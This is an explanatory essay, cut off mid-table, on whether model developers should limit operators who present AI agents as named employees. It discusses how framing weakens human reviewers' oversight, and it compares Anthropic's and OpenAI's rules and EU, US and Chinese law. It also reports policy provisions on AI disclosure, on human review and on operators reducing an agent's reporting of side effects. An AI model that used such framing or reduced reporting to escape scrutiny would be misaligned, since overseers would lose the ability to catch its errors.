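# Whether AI developers should restrict how businesses brand and personify the agents they deploy

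## What does it mean to give an AI agent a brand and a persona?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools, such as opening a file, emailing a supplier or scheduling a payment, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies with text. Most businesses that deploy agents don't train their own models. They pay a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for access to a model, build a product on it and name the product. Some choose only a product name, while others give the agent a first name, a job title, a supervisor and a place on the organisation chart. An agent's persona is the name, role, personality, voice or appearance that a business gives it.

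Persona framing means presenting an agent in ways that affect whether people see it more as a coworker or more as a tool. *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame* (Smith, 2026) quotes Kathy Gersch, who heads the consultancy Kotter, as saying there is "a very wide spectrum" between the two. A developer might care about this because many agents still depend on a person to catch their mistakes, and that person may check an agent's work differently if it feels like a coworker.

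### One agent and the people around it

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Boston University and the research arm of the Boston Consulting Group, describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm. Its finance department has an "AI employee" named Heath Ledger, which handles accounts payable (the bills the firm owes) and maintains the general ledger. It has a job title, a job description, monthly performance reviews and a place on the finance team's workflow chart. Staff reach it through a shared inbox or a chat thread.

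When an invoice arrives, the AI agent Heath Ledger extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the due date, matches the invoice to a purchase order, and drafts a short memo on any discrepancies, such as a missing order number or an odd quantity. For routine cases, it assembles a packet with a summary, supporting links and a recommendation to approve, reject or hold. Without human involvement, it can route the packet to the right budget owner, ask the submitter for missing documents, or put the invoice into the next payment run. It cannot release the money itself, and a human manager has to sign off before payment.

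Four parties are involved with this agent. The model developer trained the model and sets the terms for using it, including a usage policy, the contractual rules for everyone who uses the developer's models. Some developers also publish a behaviour specification, which describes how the model should act. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. The operator is the business that builds or deploys the product, here the mid-sized firm. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user speaks to it. A name like "Heath Ledger" would normally go there. The users are the people who interact with the agent, such as the employee who submits an invoice. The reviewer is the manager who checks the packet and approves the payment.

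In this example, the operator, the users and the reviewer all belong to the company that has a contract with the developer. The system prompt is the only part of the persona that passes through the developer's systems. The company keeps the workflow chart, the job description and the performance reviews in its own files.

Wiles and colleagues define an "AI employee" as an agent to which an organisation has assigned a standardised role, for example by giving it data access, a set of tasks or some authority to act. They add that an agent a person operates directly often uses the same technology. The term therefore covers both what the agent has permission to do and what people call it, and a rule would have to separate the two. For example, the firm could change its agent's name from Heath Ledger to "invoice processor" without changing any of its permissions.

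### Kinds of framing

"Giving the agent a persona" can mean at least seven things, and people who argue about the practice often mean different ones.

- **A product name.** The New York bank BNY calls its internal AI platform Eliza, after the wife of its founder Alexander Hamilton, according to Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*. Eliza is also a woman's name (and Claude is a man's), so the border with the next kind is blurry from the start.
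- **A human name.** Wiles gave the simplest case in Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*: start calling your spreadsheet Steve, and at some point you may come to believe that Steve made the mistake.
- **A job title.** CollectivIQ, a Boston software company, launched "Digital Direct Reports" in August 2026, as reported by Mitchell (2026), in *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles*. The roles include project management, executive support and recruitment. A title tells staff what the agent is for, which is useful. It also hints that the agent can do whatever a person with that title could do.
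- **A place on the organisation chart.** This gives the agent a reporting line and, sometimes, peers. An executive at a logistics company told Wiles and colleagues that the firm's agent, "Orion" in the paper, was "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with a job description and performance targets.
- **A human voice or face.** This runs from a cartoon avatar beside a chat box to speech that a caller could mistake for a person's.
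- **A claim to credentials.** An agent that introduces itself as a nurse or a chartered accountant implies that some professional body has examined it. Login credentials are a different matter, since they only give the agent access to a system.
- **A name that implies autonomy.** ServiceNow, a business software company, has an "Autonomous Workforce", which resolves more than 90% of the company's own first-level IT issues without human intervention, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*. Nothing in the name imitates a particular person. What it suggests is that nobody needs to check.

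A business can treat an agent much like an employee without giving it a name, as BNY does. In *Digital employees, AI bootcamps*, a CNBC report, Picker and Shah (2026) counted 134 "digital employees" at the bank, each with a distinct role and a performance evaluation but no name. According to Microsoft, each also has an avatar, a login, a supervisor and an employee number in the corporate directory. A ban on human names would not affect these agents, but it would apply to a small shop's chatbot that is called Sam and has no other human features.

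### What the reviewer is there to do

Companies tend to describe human oversight as a set of controls for the user. When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT, it promised that the system would ask permission before consequential actions and that the user could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes that promise and points out that it presents the user as the responsible party. Users also may not use the controls they have, so *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes studying how much control people hand over, what they check afterwards, and whether they take control back.

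The manager above Heath Ledger supervises by reading, testing, approving, escalating and stopping. Framing could weaken each of these in a different way, though some of these effects are more plausible than others.

Reading the packet means opening the invoice as well as the memo about it. Wiles and colleagues draw on older research into accountability, which suggests that people scrutinise material more closely when they expect others to judge their decisions. A manager who sees the packet as output from a tool will tend to regard an error in it as their own. If they see it as the work of the agent Heath Ledger, they can attribute the error to the agent, and reading only the memo starts to feel like enough.

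Testing means comparing the work with something the agent did not produce. The manager might recalculate a total, ring the vendor, or include a bad invoice to see whether the agent flags it. People rarely test colleagues this way because they assume that someone vetted them before they arrived. Human Resources Director reports that managers tend to make the same assumption about AI employees, thinking that their organisation would not have given them a bad one. A job title encourages that belief, and a claim that the agent has credentials comes close to saying that someone vetted it.

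When asked about safeguards, firms most often point to the approval step. Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to approve, and real authority, the effective control that comes from having the information. A manager who signs whatever arrives marked "approve" still has formal authority but has given up real authority. Even in well-run operations, there is pressure to approve. Microsoft recounts that reviewers at BNY were sending back some of the payment agent's responses out of habit, though the responses were not wrong, and that the team dealt with this as it would with a new hire, through coaching and retraining. That may have been sensible, but trying to reduce needless rejections could also discourage a few necessary ones.

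Escalating means passing work to someone else for a further check. It is sometimes a real precaution, but a manager who forwards the packet without reading it only looks cautious and has just handed the job to someone else. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," Wiles told Human Resources Director. The second reviewer may then assume that the first one read it.

Stopping means halting the agent or taking over its task. The link to framing is most speculative here, but it still matters because Heath Ledger schedules invoices without asking anyone. The only protection before sign-off is a person who notices a pattern and intervenes, and a name that implies autonomy suggests that nobody has to watch. Monthly performance reviews might also do some harm if a manager saves a recurring fault for the next review when they should switch the agent off that afternoon.

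Vigilance is how carefully a reviewer checks, and the best way to measure it, where possible, is to count the errors they find. Overreliance is narrower and means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. A manager who signs a correct invoice without reading it has shown poor vigilance but not overreliance, and nobody will notice the lapse until an incorrect invoice comes through.

All five steps stem from what Wiles and colleagues call an accountability wedge, a gap between who seems responsible and who can face consequences. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." But a firm can discipline a manager or withhold a bonus, and it can't penalize the technology. If the manager stops feeling responsible, nobody who can be held accountable is still looking for mistakes.

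### The customer and the reviewer

Much of the public worry about humanlike AI concerns deception, as when a customer chats with "Anna" from support and never learns that Anna is software. The usual remedy is AI disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI or that AI was used.

The manager above Heath Ledger knows that the agent is software and may have helped to set it up, but could still check its work less carefully because of the role it occupies. Telling them again that it is an AI adds nothing. Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment on managers from their survey and found weaker checking only among those whose firms already had agents on the org chart. The "AI employee" description used in the experiment stated openly that the drafter was a generative AI system.

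Both problems can arise from one agent. BNY has a digital employee for client payment inquiries. In Microsoft's account, a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 am New York time to ask why a transfer hasn't settled. The agent pulls records from several systems, drafts a reply in a suitable tone, and queues it for a human manager to review. This raises a disclosure question, whether the client should know that software wrote the draft, and a vigilance question, whether the manager reads the draft properly before it goes out. Even a perfect disclosure rule would not settle the vigilance question, which is harder for a developer's usage policy to address and is the main issue in the argument over "AI employees".

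### How common the practice is

The best figures come from a survey that Wiles and colleagues ran before their experiment. They questioned 1,261 managers, 53% in finance and 47% in human resources, recruited through a research firm's network of professionals. Respondents had to work in the private sector, have at least two years' experience, manage people or review others' work, and review documents in their field at least quarterly. Two-thirds were directors, vice-presidents or executives, and about 85% were in the United States. The draft paper dates the survey to January 2025, but this looks like an error because the registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), places the study in January 2026.

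Of these managers, 23% reported that their company lists AI agents on its organisation or work charts. In the question, "AI agents" meant software that takes on tasks or roles, not people in AI-related jobs. 31% said that their leaders present AI as employees or teammates.

These are percentages of managers, not firms, and large employers have more managers. Of the respondents with agents on the chart, 31% worked at companies with more than 10,000 staff, against 17% of the rest. The respondents were also keen on AI, and around 80% used a language model at least weekly. I would not read 23% as an estimate for business at large, but it does show that the practice had spread well beyond a few publicity-minded firms by early 2026.

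The survey also suggests that a firm can present AI as both a "tool" and a "teammate". Among managers with agents on their organisation chart, 51% said that their organisation frames AI as a teammate and 76% said that it frames AI as a tool, so many must hear both. Although some firms already list agents on their charts, only about a third of managers in the experiment's comparison group said they would be comfortable with an AI agent on their own.

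BNY is the best-documented operator. It had more than 100 digital employees in October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). By February 2026 it had 134, working alongside about 48,100 people, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Each can consist of several agents, with a login and an email address. The bank's first payments agent only worked out which country a vendor's address was in, corrected the country code, and submitted the payment for a human to review. Microsoft, which is one of the bank's suppliers, says such a check takes under 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes. BNY's human resources staff are now building a "Digital Employee Agency" to handle onboarding, scorecards and offboarding.

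The models behind these personas are interchangeable. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) names BNY among the users of Anthropic's model, while Axios reports that BNY's platform gives the bank access to all the major language models. The bank could therefore replace one developer's model with another's, which would also change the usage policy that applies, while the digital employee kept its avatar and employee number.

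Other operators have met more resistance. The software company Lattice announced in summer 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human workers, then withdrew some of their "rights" after a backlash, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. The practice is also found in Japan, where one IT company has a department staffed entirely by AI, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Employees* (2026). AI developers use this vocabulary too. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released tools for managing teams of agents since April 2026, many of them advertised as digital colleagues, according to O'Donnell (2026) in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*.

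## What do model developers' rules already say about personas?

Usage policies and behaviour specifications both affect the persona an operator can give an agent. A developer can suspend or cut off a company that breaks its usage policy, and it trains its models to follow its behaviour specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior".

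The difference between a contract and a behaviour specification matters for an agent like Heath Ledger, the "AI employee" that handles a firm's bills. A contract could forbid the firm to put the agent on its workflow chart, but a behaviour specification couldn't, because the model never sees the chart. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec that when a business connects a model to its own product, the model has no way of knowing whether there is a separate user, or how its output relates to what that user sees. Even with a system prompt that names it Heath Ledger, the model can't tell whether a manager thinks of it as a colleague or a program.

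The documents use different words for the same parties. Anthropic's policy applies to "users", meaning both businesses and the people who chat with their products. OpenAI's Model Spec calls a business that deploys an agent a "developer".

### Anthropic's usage policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. It prohibits some uses for everyone, sets extra requirements for high-risk uses, and gives guidelines for certain products, including consumer chatbots and agents.

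Anthropic prohibits fake personas in two places. Under disinformation, it bans personas that mislead audiences about where content came from, or that aim "to convince people they are interacting with a human when they are not". A separate ban on deceptive campaigns covers fake reviews, networks of false accounts and bots that claim to be human. Both bans depend on the purpose of the persona. An operator can call its support agent Anna and give it a warm manner and a cartoon face, as long as the operator isn't trying to convince people that Anna is human. Anthropic also exempts parody, satire and fiction that the operator clearly discloses.

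Under Anthropic's disclosure rule, consumer-facing chatbots and agents that communicate directly with external users must tell those users that they are dealing with an AI, at least at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. The operator doesn't have to name Anthropic, Claude or the model, so it can keep its supplier secret.

The guideline's wording is ambiguous. "Consumer-facing" could describe only the chatbots or the agents too, and Anthropic doesn't define "external users". BNY's agent for payment inquiries is a borderline case. The fund manager who emails from Hong Kong is outside the bank but is a business client, and a human manager reviews the agent's draft before it is sent. On the most natural reading, the guideline doesn't require the bank to tell the client that software wrote the draft, though the law might.

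Anthropic's high-risk requirements come closer to describing the reviewer's job. They apply to recommendations in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. Before an operator delivers such a recommendation as advice or acts on it, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus a licence where the law requires one for the work, and remains responsible for the accuracy of the result. The person who receives the advice, or is the subject of the decision, must also be told that AI helped produce it.

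In those areas, the policy makes the qualified reviewer answerable for an AI's mistake, contrary to the manager who told Wiles and colleagues that such a mistake is "on the technology". In other areas, Anthropic makes operators responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with the policy, including when an agent acts through a browser or a connected system. The company decides which of its staff must answer for an error.

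Almost none of Heath Ledger's work falls under the high-risk requirements. The finance category covers personalised investment recommendations and help with an individual's taxes, not paying suppliers. Anthropic also excludes business operations that "do not advise or decide about a specific individual". It separately excludes carrying out a decision that a person has already made.

This seems to be because Anthropic wrote these requirements to protect the individual affected. Where the law allows, it even waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour that individual, such as paying an insurance claim. An insurer's agent could then pay a claim that it should have refused, with nobody checking, because the loss would fall on the insurer. If Heath Ledger pays a forged invoice, the firm likewise loses its own money, and Anthropic leaves it to the firm to prevent that.

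In human resources, an agent that screens candidates, sets shifts or evaluates a worker's performance makes high-risk recommendations. CollectivIQ sells an AI "direct report" for recruitment. If an operator built something similar on Claude to rank applicants, it would need a qualified reviewer and would have to tell applicants that it was using AI. Wiles and colleagues surveyed managers from both finance and human resources, so these requirements are relevant to only part of the group they studied.

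Anthropic also bans products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making", which, read broadly, might cover persona framing. A critic could argue that calling software an employee impairs the decisions of whoever checks its work. That argument looks weak when the business deploying it openly says that the employee is an AI and presumably wants that person to catch its mistakes.

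### How Anthropic's rules changed

Operators have more duties to tell people about AI under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) than they had under its 2023 rules. The policy replaced the earlier Acceptable Use Policy on 6 June 2024. In its summary of the changes, Anthropic listed new disclosure requirements for organisations that use its tools and specific high-risk use cases that carry additional requirements.

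In its 2025 update, Anthropic narrowed the rules for high-risk uses, explaining that they applied only when the model's output was consumer-facing, and not to dealings between businesses. The current policy is broader and does not state that limit. It applies the requirements to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, but excludes business operations that don't concern a specific individual.

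Whether the human-review rule applies now depends on whom the decision affects, rather than on who receives the output. Under the 2025 wording, a company whose agent ranked job applicants for its own recruiters could have argued that the shortlist never reached a consumer. That argument no longer works, because the applicants are individuals and ranking them is on the list. The revision brought some internal agents clearly under the rule, but it did not address names or job titles.

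### What Claude does under a persona

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lets operators give Claude a different name and personality. Operators can also tell Claude not to reveal which model a product runs on. Claude may then decline to answer, but it shouldn't directly deny being Claude. It must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and operators can't override that rule. The rule doesn't stop Claude from staying in character when a user asks it to play a sea captain and then asks the captain whether he is human, because the user already knows the answer.

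This backs up the usage policy. An operator that removes the notice that Anna is an AI breaks its contract, but a customer who asks Anna whether she is an AI still gets an honest answer. Customers who never think to ask are much less protected.

The manager who checks Heath Ledger's work has no reason to ask. Anthropic's constitution also uses workplace comparisons. It likens the operator to a fairly trusted employer and describes Claude's broad role as that of an "AI collaborator", though it acknowledges that the word can suggest more shared ownership than Claude has. Anthropic evidently thought about what a role word implies when instructing the model, but it gives operators no matching advice about what to call the agent in front of their staff.

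### OpenAI's usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They have no separate clause on bots that pose as people and no general requirement to tell users they are talking to an AI. OpenAI's agreement with its business customers may add further duties. Under the usage policies alone, an operator that doesn't tell users Anna is an AI is in breach only if that silence amounts to deceit.

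OpenAI is stricter about professional credentials. An operator may not offer tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also may not "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials or ...". This is the most direct limit on personas in either company's policy, and because it covers implied claims, it can apply to a job title.

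An agent called "Dana, registered nurse" would violate OpenAI's ban, but one called "Dana from scheduling" would not. Other titles are harder to classify. "In-house counsel" implies a licence to practise law. "Controller" implies less, because the person who runs a company's accounts may or may not be a chartered accountant. OpenAI doesn't limit the ban to claims that customers hear, which suggests that it also covers titles on an internal chart. But the ban appears within a rule about advice to others, so an operator could argue for a narrower reading. Anthropic also forbids people to misrepresent professional credentials, but in a clause about fake IDs and falsified records that doesn't mention credentials claimed for an AI.

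OpenAI's rule on human review became broader this autumn. A November 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* prohibits automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The current text covers high-stakes *actions*, including decisions, transactions and submitted forms, if the result could seriously affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or another important interest. This wording suits agents better because an agent can do harm by submitting the wrong form without making an obvious decision.

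OpenAI lists financial activities as a sensitive area, so this rule might occasionally apply to Heath Ledger. Whether an invoice is paid is consequential for a sole trader who needs the money for rent, but a multinational supplier probably doesn't count as a person under the rule. Either way, the firm complies if a manager approves the payment before it goes out.

OpenAI asks for "human review" but doesn't say how thorough it must be, so a firm whose manager approves every packet unread could still claim that a human reviewed each payment. Anthropic demands meaningful review by a qualified person, which is closer to what Wiles and colleagues call real authority, though for a narrower range of work.

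OpenAI also bans using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. The name of the firm's agent, Heath Ledger, puns on accounting and is also that of a late film actor. Using the name alone probably breaks no rule, but the firm would have to consider the ban if it gave the agent the actor's face or voice.

The changelog attached to the policies shows that OpenAI once supervised operators more closely. In March 2022 it organised its rules around "App Review", a process in which operators submitted their applications for approval, so somebody at OpenAI could have looked at a product, including its persona, before any customer used it. By late October, operators who followed the policies no longer had to wait for approval, and in November OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications. It relied instead on a mix of automated and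 manual monitoring. The 2026 revision brings back prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for companies that merely build a model into their own products.

### The Model Spec and "Fred"

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by authority to determine which ones the model should follow when they conflict. Root-level rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by the operator's, the user's, and finally defaults that context alone can override. A persona is normally an operator instruction, so the model should adopt it unless a higher-level rule forbids it.

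OpenAI gives operators "broad latitude" here, on the theory that operators who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That is plausible for a shopper, who can leave a store if they dislike its chatbot, but the manager who reviews Heath Ledger's packets and the employee who submits an invoice can't choose a different agent. A firm that pays forged invoices loses money, which provides some market discipline, but this works slowly, and the firm may never trace the loss to the agent's job title.

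A persona can also conceal which company supplied the model. OpenAI's Model Spec has used the example of a bot called Fred, whose operator tells it to hide its underlying model. An operator may have ordinary commercial reasons for this, such as keeping its choice of model from rivals or being able to switch suppliers without customers noticing. A bot can keep the secret by declining to answer or by answering falsely, but only a false answer deceives the user. Hiding the supplier has little bearing on weak checking, however, because a manager who learns which company trained Heath Ledger has no particular reason to read the next invoice more carefully.

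OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since the summer. Its *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A model that is clear about its limits could correct some of the impression that a job title gives.

A larger rewrite followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line and found them "philosophically and practically similar", with the order of authority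 fundamentally unchanged. Operators therefore probably have much the same freedom over personas as before. Mowshowitz also found many new examples, so an operator would be unwise to plan a product around an old one such as Fred.

Two of the October changes could affect a reviewer regardless of the agent's name. Mowshowitz reports that a new section requires GPT to support human oversight, make its actions legible and flag signs that oversight has been compromised. An agent that followed these rules well would write memos that are easier to check. It might also point out that a manager was approving long packets within seconds, though that is a generous reading of "compromised".

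The other change has the opposite effect. OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects, the unintended consequences of an agent's actions, from the root level to the user level. Users and operators can explicitly override user-level principles, so a business could instruct its agent to report less about what it changed along the way, which would leave the reviewer with less information. Mowshowitz regretted the move but also relayed an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do.

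OpenAI also uses workplace comparisons. Its October 2025 Spec calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool", and its September 2025 release notes compare an agent to a consultant who works for a client within an agreed scope. The consultant comparison is a sensible way to tell the model to stay within its permissions. But a reviewer who sees the same comparison could assume the agent knows more than they do, since people generally hire consultants for expertise they lack.

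### The two developers compared

The table sets out the main rules. Entries on the usage policies refer to the versions in force since November 2026.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a human | Bans personas meant to convince people that they are dealing with a human. Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. | Bans deceit and impersonation in general terms. |
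| AI disclosure | Requires it for consumer-facing chatbots and agents that deal with external users, and for people affected by high-risk recommendations. The operator need not name Claude. | Sets no general duty in the usage policies. |
| Credentials | Bans misrepresenting professional credentials. | Bans stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. |
| Companion personas | Has no general rule on companions, but bans erotic chats and sets extra guidelines for products serving minors. | Discourages isolation and emotional reliance through a root-level section added to the Model Spec in October 2025. Bans sexual or violent roleplay involving minors. |
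| Human review | Requires meaningful review by a qualified person, who remains responsible, in eleven high-risk areas. | Requires human review of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas. |
| Presenting an agent as an employee | No rule. | No rule. |

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI set their own terms, so an operator that builds on one of their models can't use this table to work out its duties. It also can't assume that a persona one developer allows will be allowed by another.

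### An agent that everyone knows is an AI

Suppose the firm builds Heath Ledger on Claude or GPT, announces it as the finance team's new AI employee and puts it on the organization chart. The bans on posing as a human don't apply, because the firm openly calls the agent an AI. Anthropic's disclosure rule concerns external users, and the staff already know the agent is an AI. If a clerk asks the agent whether it is a person, it will truthfully say no, which the clerk already knew. The openly labelled "AI employee" that Wiles and colleagues tested on managers would comply with all of these rules.

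Only OpenAI's credentials rule might make the firm change the agent's title, and only if the title implied a professional qualification, so "accounts payable specialist" is fine. Neither company restricts ordinary job titles, human names, reporting lines or performance reviews for an agent that the operator openly describes as AI.

Developers already make rules about what happens inside a workplace, so a refusal to do so doesn't explain this gap. OpenAI bans inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic requires human review when a model recommends changes to someone's shifts or pay. Both rules cover cases where the AI could harm the worker. When a firm presents an agent as an employee, the worker's role is to catch the agent's errors, and a missed error harms someone else, such as the firm or a supplier who doesn't get paid.

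The nearest precedent is OpenAI's approach to companions. Someone who chats with an AI companion every evening usually knows that it is an AI, but may come to depend on it anyway. OpenAI evidently didn't think that knowledge was enough protection, because the "real-world ties" section of its Spec applies even when a person sees the assistant as a type of companion, and no operator can override it. The same reasoning could extend to a manager who knows that Heath Ledger is software but checks its work as if it came from a trusted colleague. The remedy is harder to apply in that case, because a companion encourages reliance largely through what it says, which OpenAI can influence through training, while much of Heath Ledger's standing comes from a chart that the model is never shown.

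For some agents, Anthropic's policy may already cover the harm without mentioning how the agent is presented. If recruiters approve an AI recruiter's shortlists with little scrutiny because they think of it as a capable colleague, they haven't meaningfully reviewed them, and the operator is in breach whether the agent is called Steve or "candidate ranking tool". But a finance manager who approves invoices from an agent called Heath Ledger with little scrutiny, for the same reason, doesn't break any Anthropic rule.

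## What does the law say about names, titles and humanlike AI?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China stops a firm from calling its agent an employee. Legislators have worked on related problems, such as customers who don't know they are talking to software, AI companions that people become attached to, and chatbots that pose as doctors. The closest legal precedent concerns Tesla's use of the word "Autopilot". California spent almost five years on the matter, and regulators thought the word might lead drivers to supervise their cars less carefully.

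### Being told that it is an AI

Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they learn it is an AI no later than the start of the interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect a few days earlier, postponed other parts of the Act, but the law firm Cobalt notes that Article 50 kept its date. Part of the article was delayed, however. According to another firm, Paul, Weiss, generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in machine-readable form, and a related requirement on detecting watermarks starts in February 2027. Neither delay affects the disclosure duty in Article 50(1).

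The provider is whoever puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. This is usually the operator or the company that sold the operator the agent, not the model developer. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also count a firm that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider. They encourage model developers to help, but Article 50 doesn't expressly cover models.

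The Commission expects an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the AI agent Heath Ledger emails a vendor in Lyon about a missing order number, the vendor should learn both facts. Calling the agent an "assistant" is too vague to count as disclosure. A provider can skip the notice if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. A humanlike persona is lawful, but a human-sounding voice or a photograph of a person makes this exemption harder to claim.

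The guidelines would also apply to the BNY agent that drafts replies to payment inquiries if the client were in Europe. The bank would not have to tell the client that software wrote the draft if a human had properly reviewed it and sent it as the main correspondent. The possibility of human review isn't enough, so a manager who forwarded drafts unread could put the bank in breach.

The duty mostly does not apply inside the firm, although the European Commission gives avoiding overreliance as one purpose of Article 50(1). The Commission's examples of an obvious AI include an internal assistant for properly trained staff who know that they are using one, in departments such as human resources, procurement or compliance. The manager who reviews Heath Ledger's packets would normally fit that description, even though the review seems to be one of the key steps, such as authorisation and validation,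 at which the Commission wants agents to identify themselves to the people instructing them.

American rules on bots come mainly from the states, and they protect consumers. California's 2018 bot law (SB 1001) forbids using a bot online to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Under Utah's law, as amended in 2025, a business must disclose that a consumer is dealing with AI if the consumer clearly asks, and licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions. Maine's 2025 law requires a notice when a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human.

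New York and California have gone further on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires such a notice whenever a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, and regular reminders for users the operator knows are minors. As enacted, New York's law excludes systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, and California's excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's operational purposes.

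### Humanlike design itself

China regulates the humanlike quality of some AI services directly. Five agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, published interim measures on humanlike interaction services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The December 2025 draft prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence.

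Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reports that the measures cover services for the public in China that simulate human traits and provide sustained emotional interaction. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft left out companies' in-house use. Tech Jack Solutions, a less authoritative source, reports that the final version also excludes customer service bots and productivity tools. So even the strictest rules on humanlike AI have roughly the same limits as New York's, and a Shanghai firm can presumably give its invoice agent a name and a supervisor.

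### Professional titles

The law is strictest about titles that imply a licence. California already reserves certain terms for licensed health professionals. Since January 2026, AB 489 has let the state enforce those restrictions against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the terms in its advertising or functionality, which includes what the agent calls itself in conversation. It also bans any suggestion that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice. The legislature plainly had patients in mind, but the ban isn't limited to systems that patients use, so a hospital would be wise not to call an internal triage agent "Nurse Ada".

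The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check its legal output. Under the final order, from early 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. California's AB 489 has no such exception, so a chatbot can't imply that it is a nurse however well it performs. OpenAI's usage policies take the same approach as AB 489.

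The FTC also protects small businesses as buyers. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which marketed conversational software as a substitute for human sales staff, for allegedly deceiving small businesses about earnings and refunds. A vendor that sells an "AI accountant" as equal to a human one should therefore have evidence for that claim. This kind of rule largely doesn't apply to a firm that builds its own agent and gives it a job title, because the firm isn't selling the agent.

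### Supervision and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the reviewer's problem. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Article 26 requires whoever deploys a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

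These duties haven't started. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the EU has moved most of its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties will apply only to listed uses, which include recruitment, promotion, evaluating workers and deciding whether an individual gets credit, but not paying suppliers. Anthropic's list of high-risk areas has much the same gap.

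Article 14 also does not specify how a provider should keep a supervisor aware of automation bias. A lenient regulator might accept an on-screen warning, but a stricter one could ask whether a firm undermines its own warning by introducing its recruiting agent as "your new colleague Anna". No court has decided this, and the text does not mention names or titles.

### What drivers read into "Autopilot"

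Tesla's Autopilot kept a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation, which means the driver must supervise it constantly and take over when it fails. This is like the reviewer's job, but faster and more dangerous.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tested what drivers would infer from a system's name alone. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018. Each driver answered questions about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random. According to IIHS's *Knowledge gap* (2019), the interviewers did not mention the brands or describe what the systems did. They asked which behaviours would be safe while the system was on. The percentages who answered "safe" come from a slide deck, *Driving Automation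 Research Program* (Teoh, 2019), and are based on about 800 answers per name.

| Behaviour | Autopilot | ProPilot Assist | Driving Assistant Plus | Super Cruise | Traffic Jam Assist |
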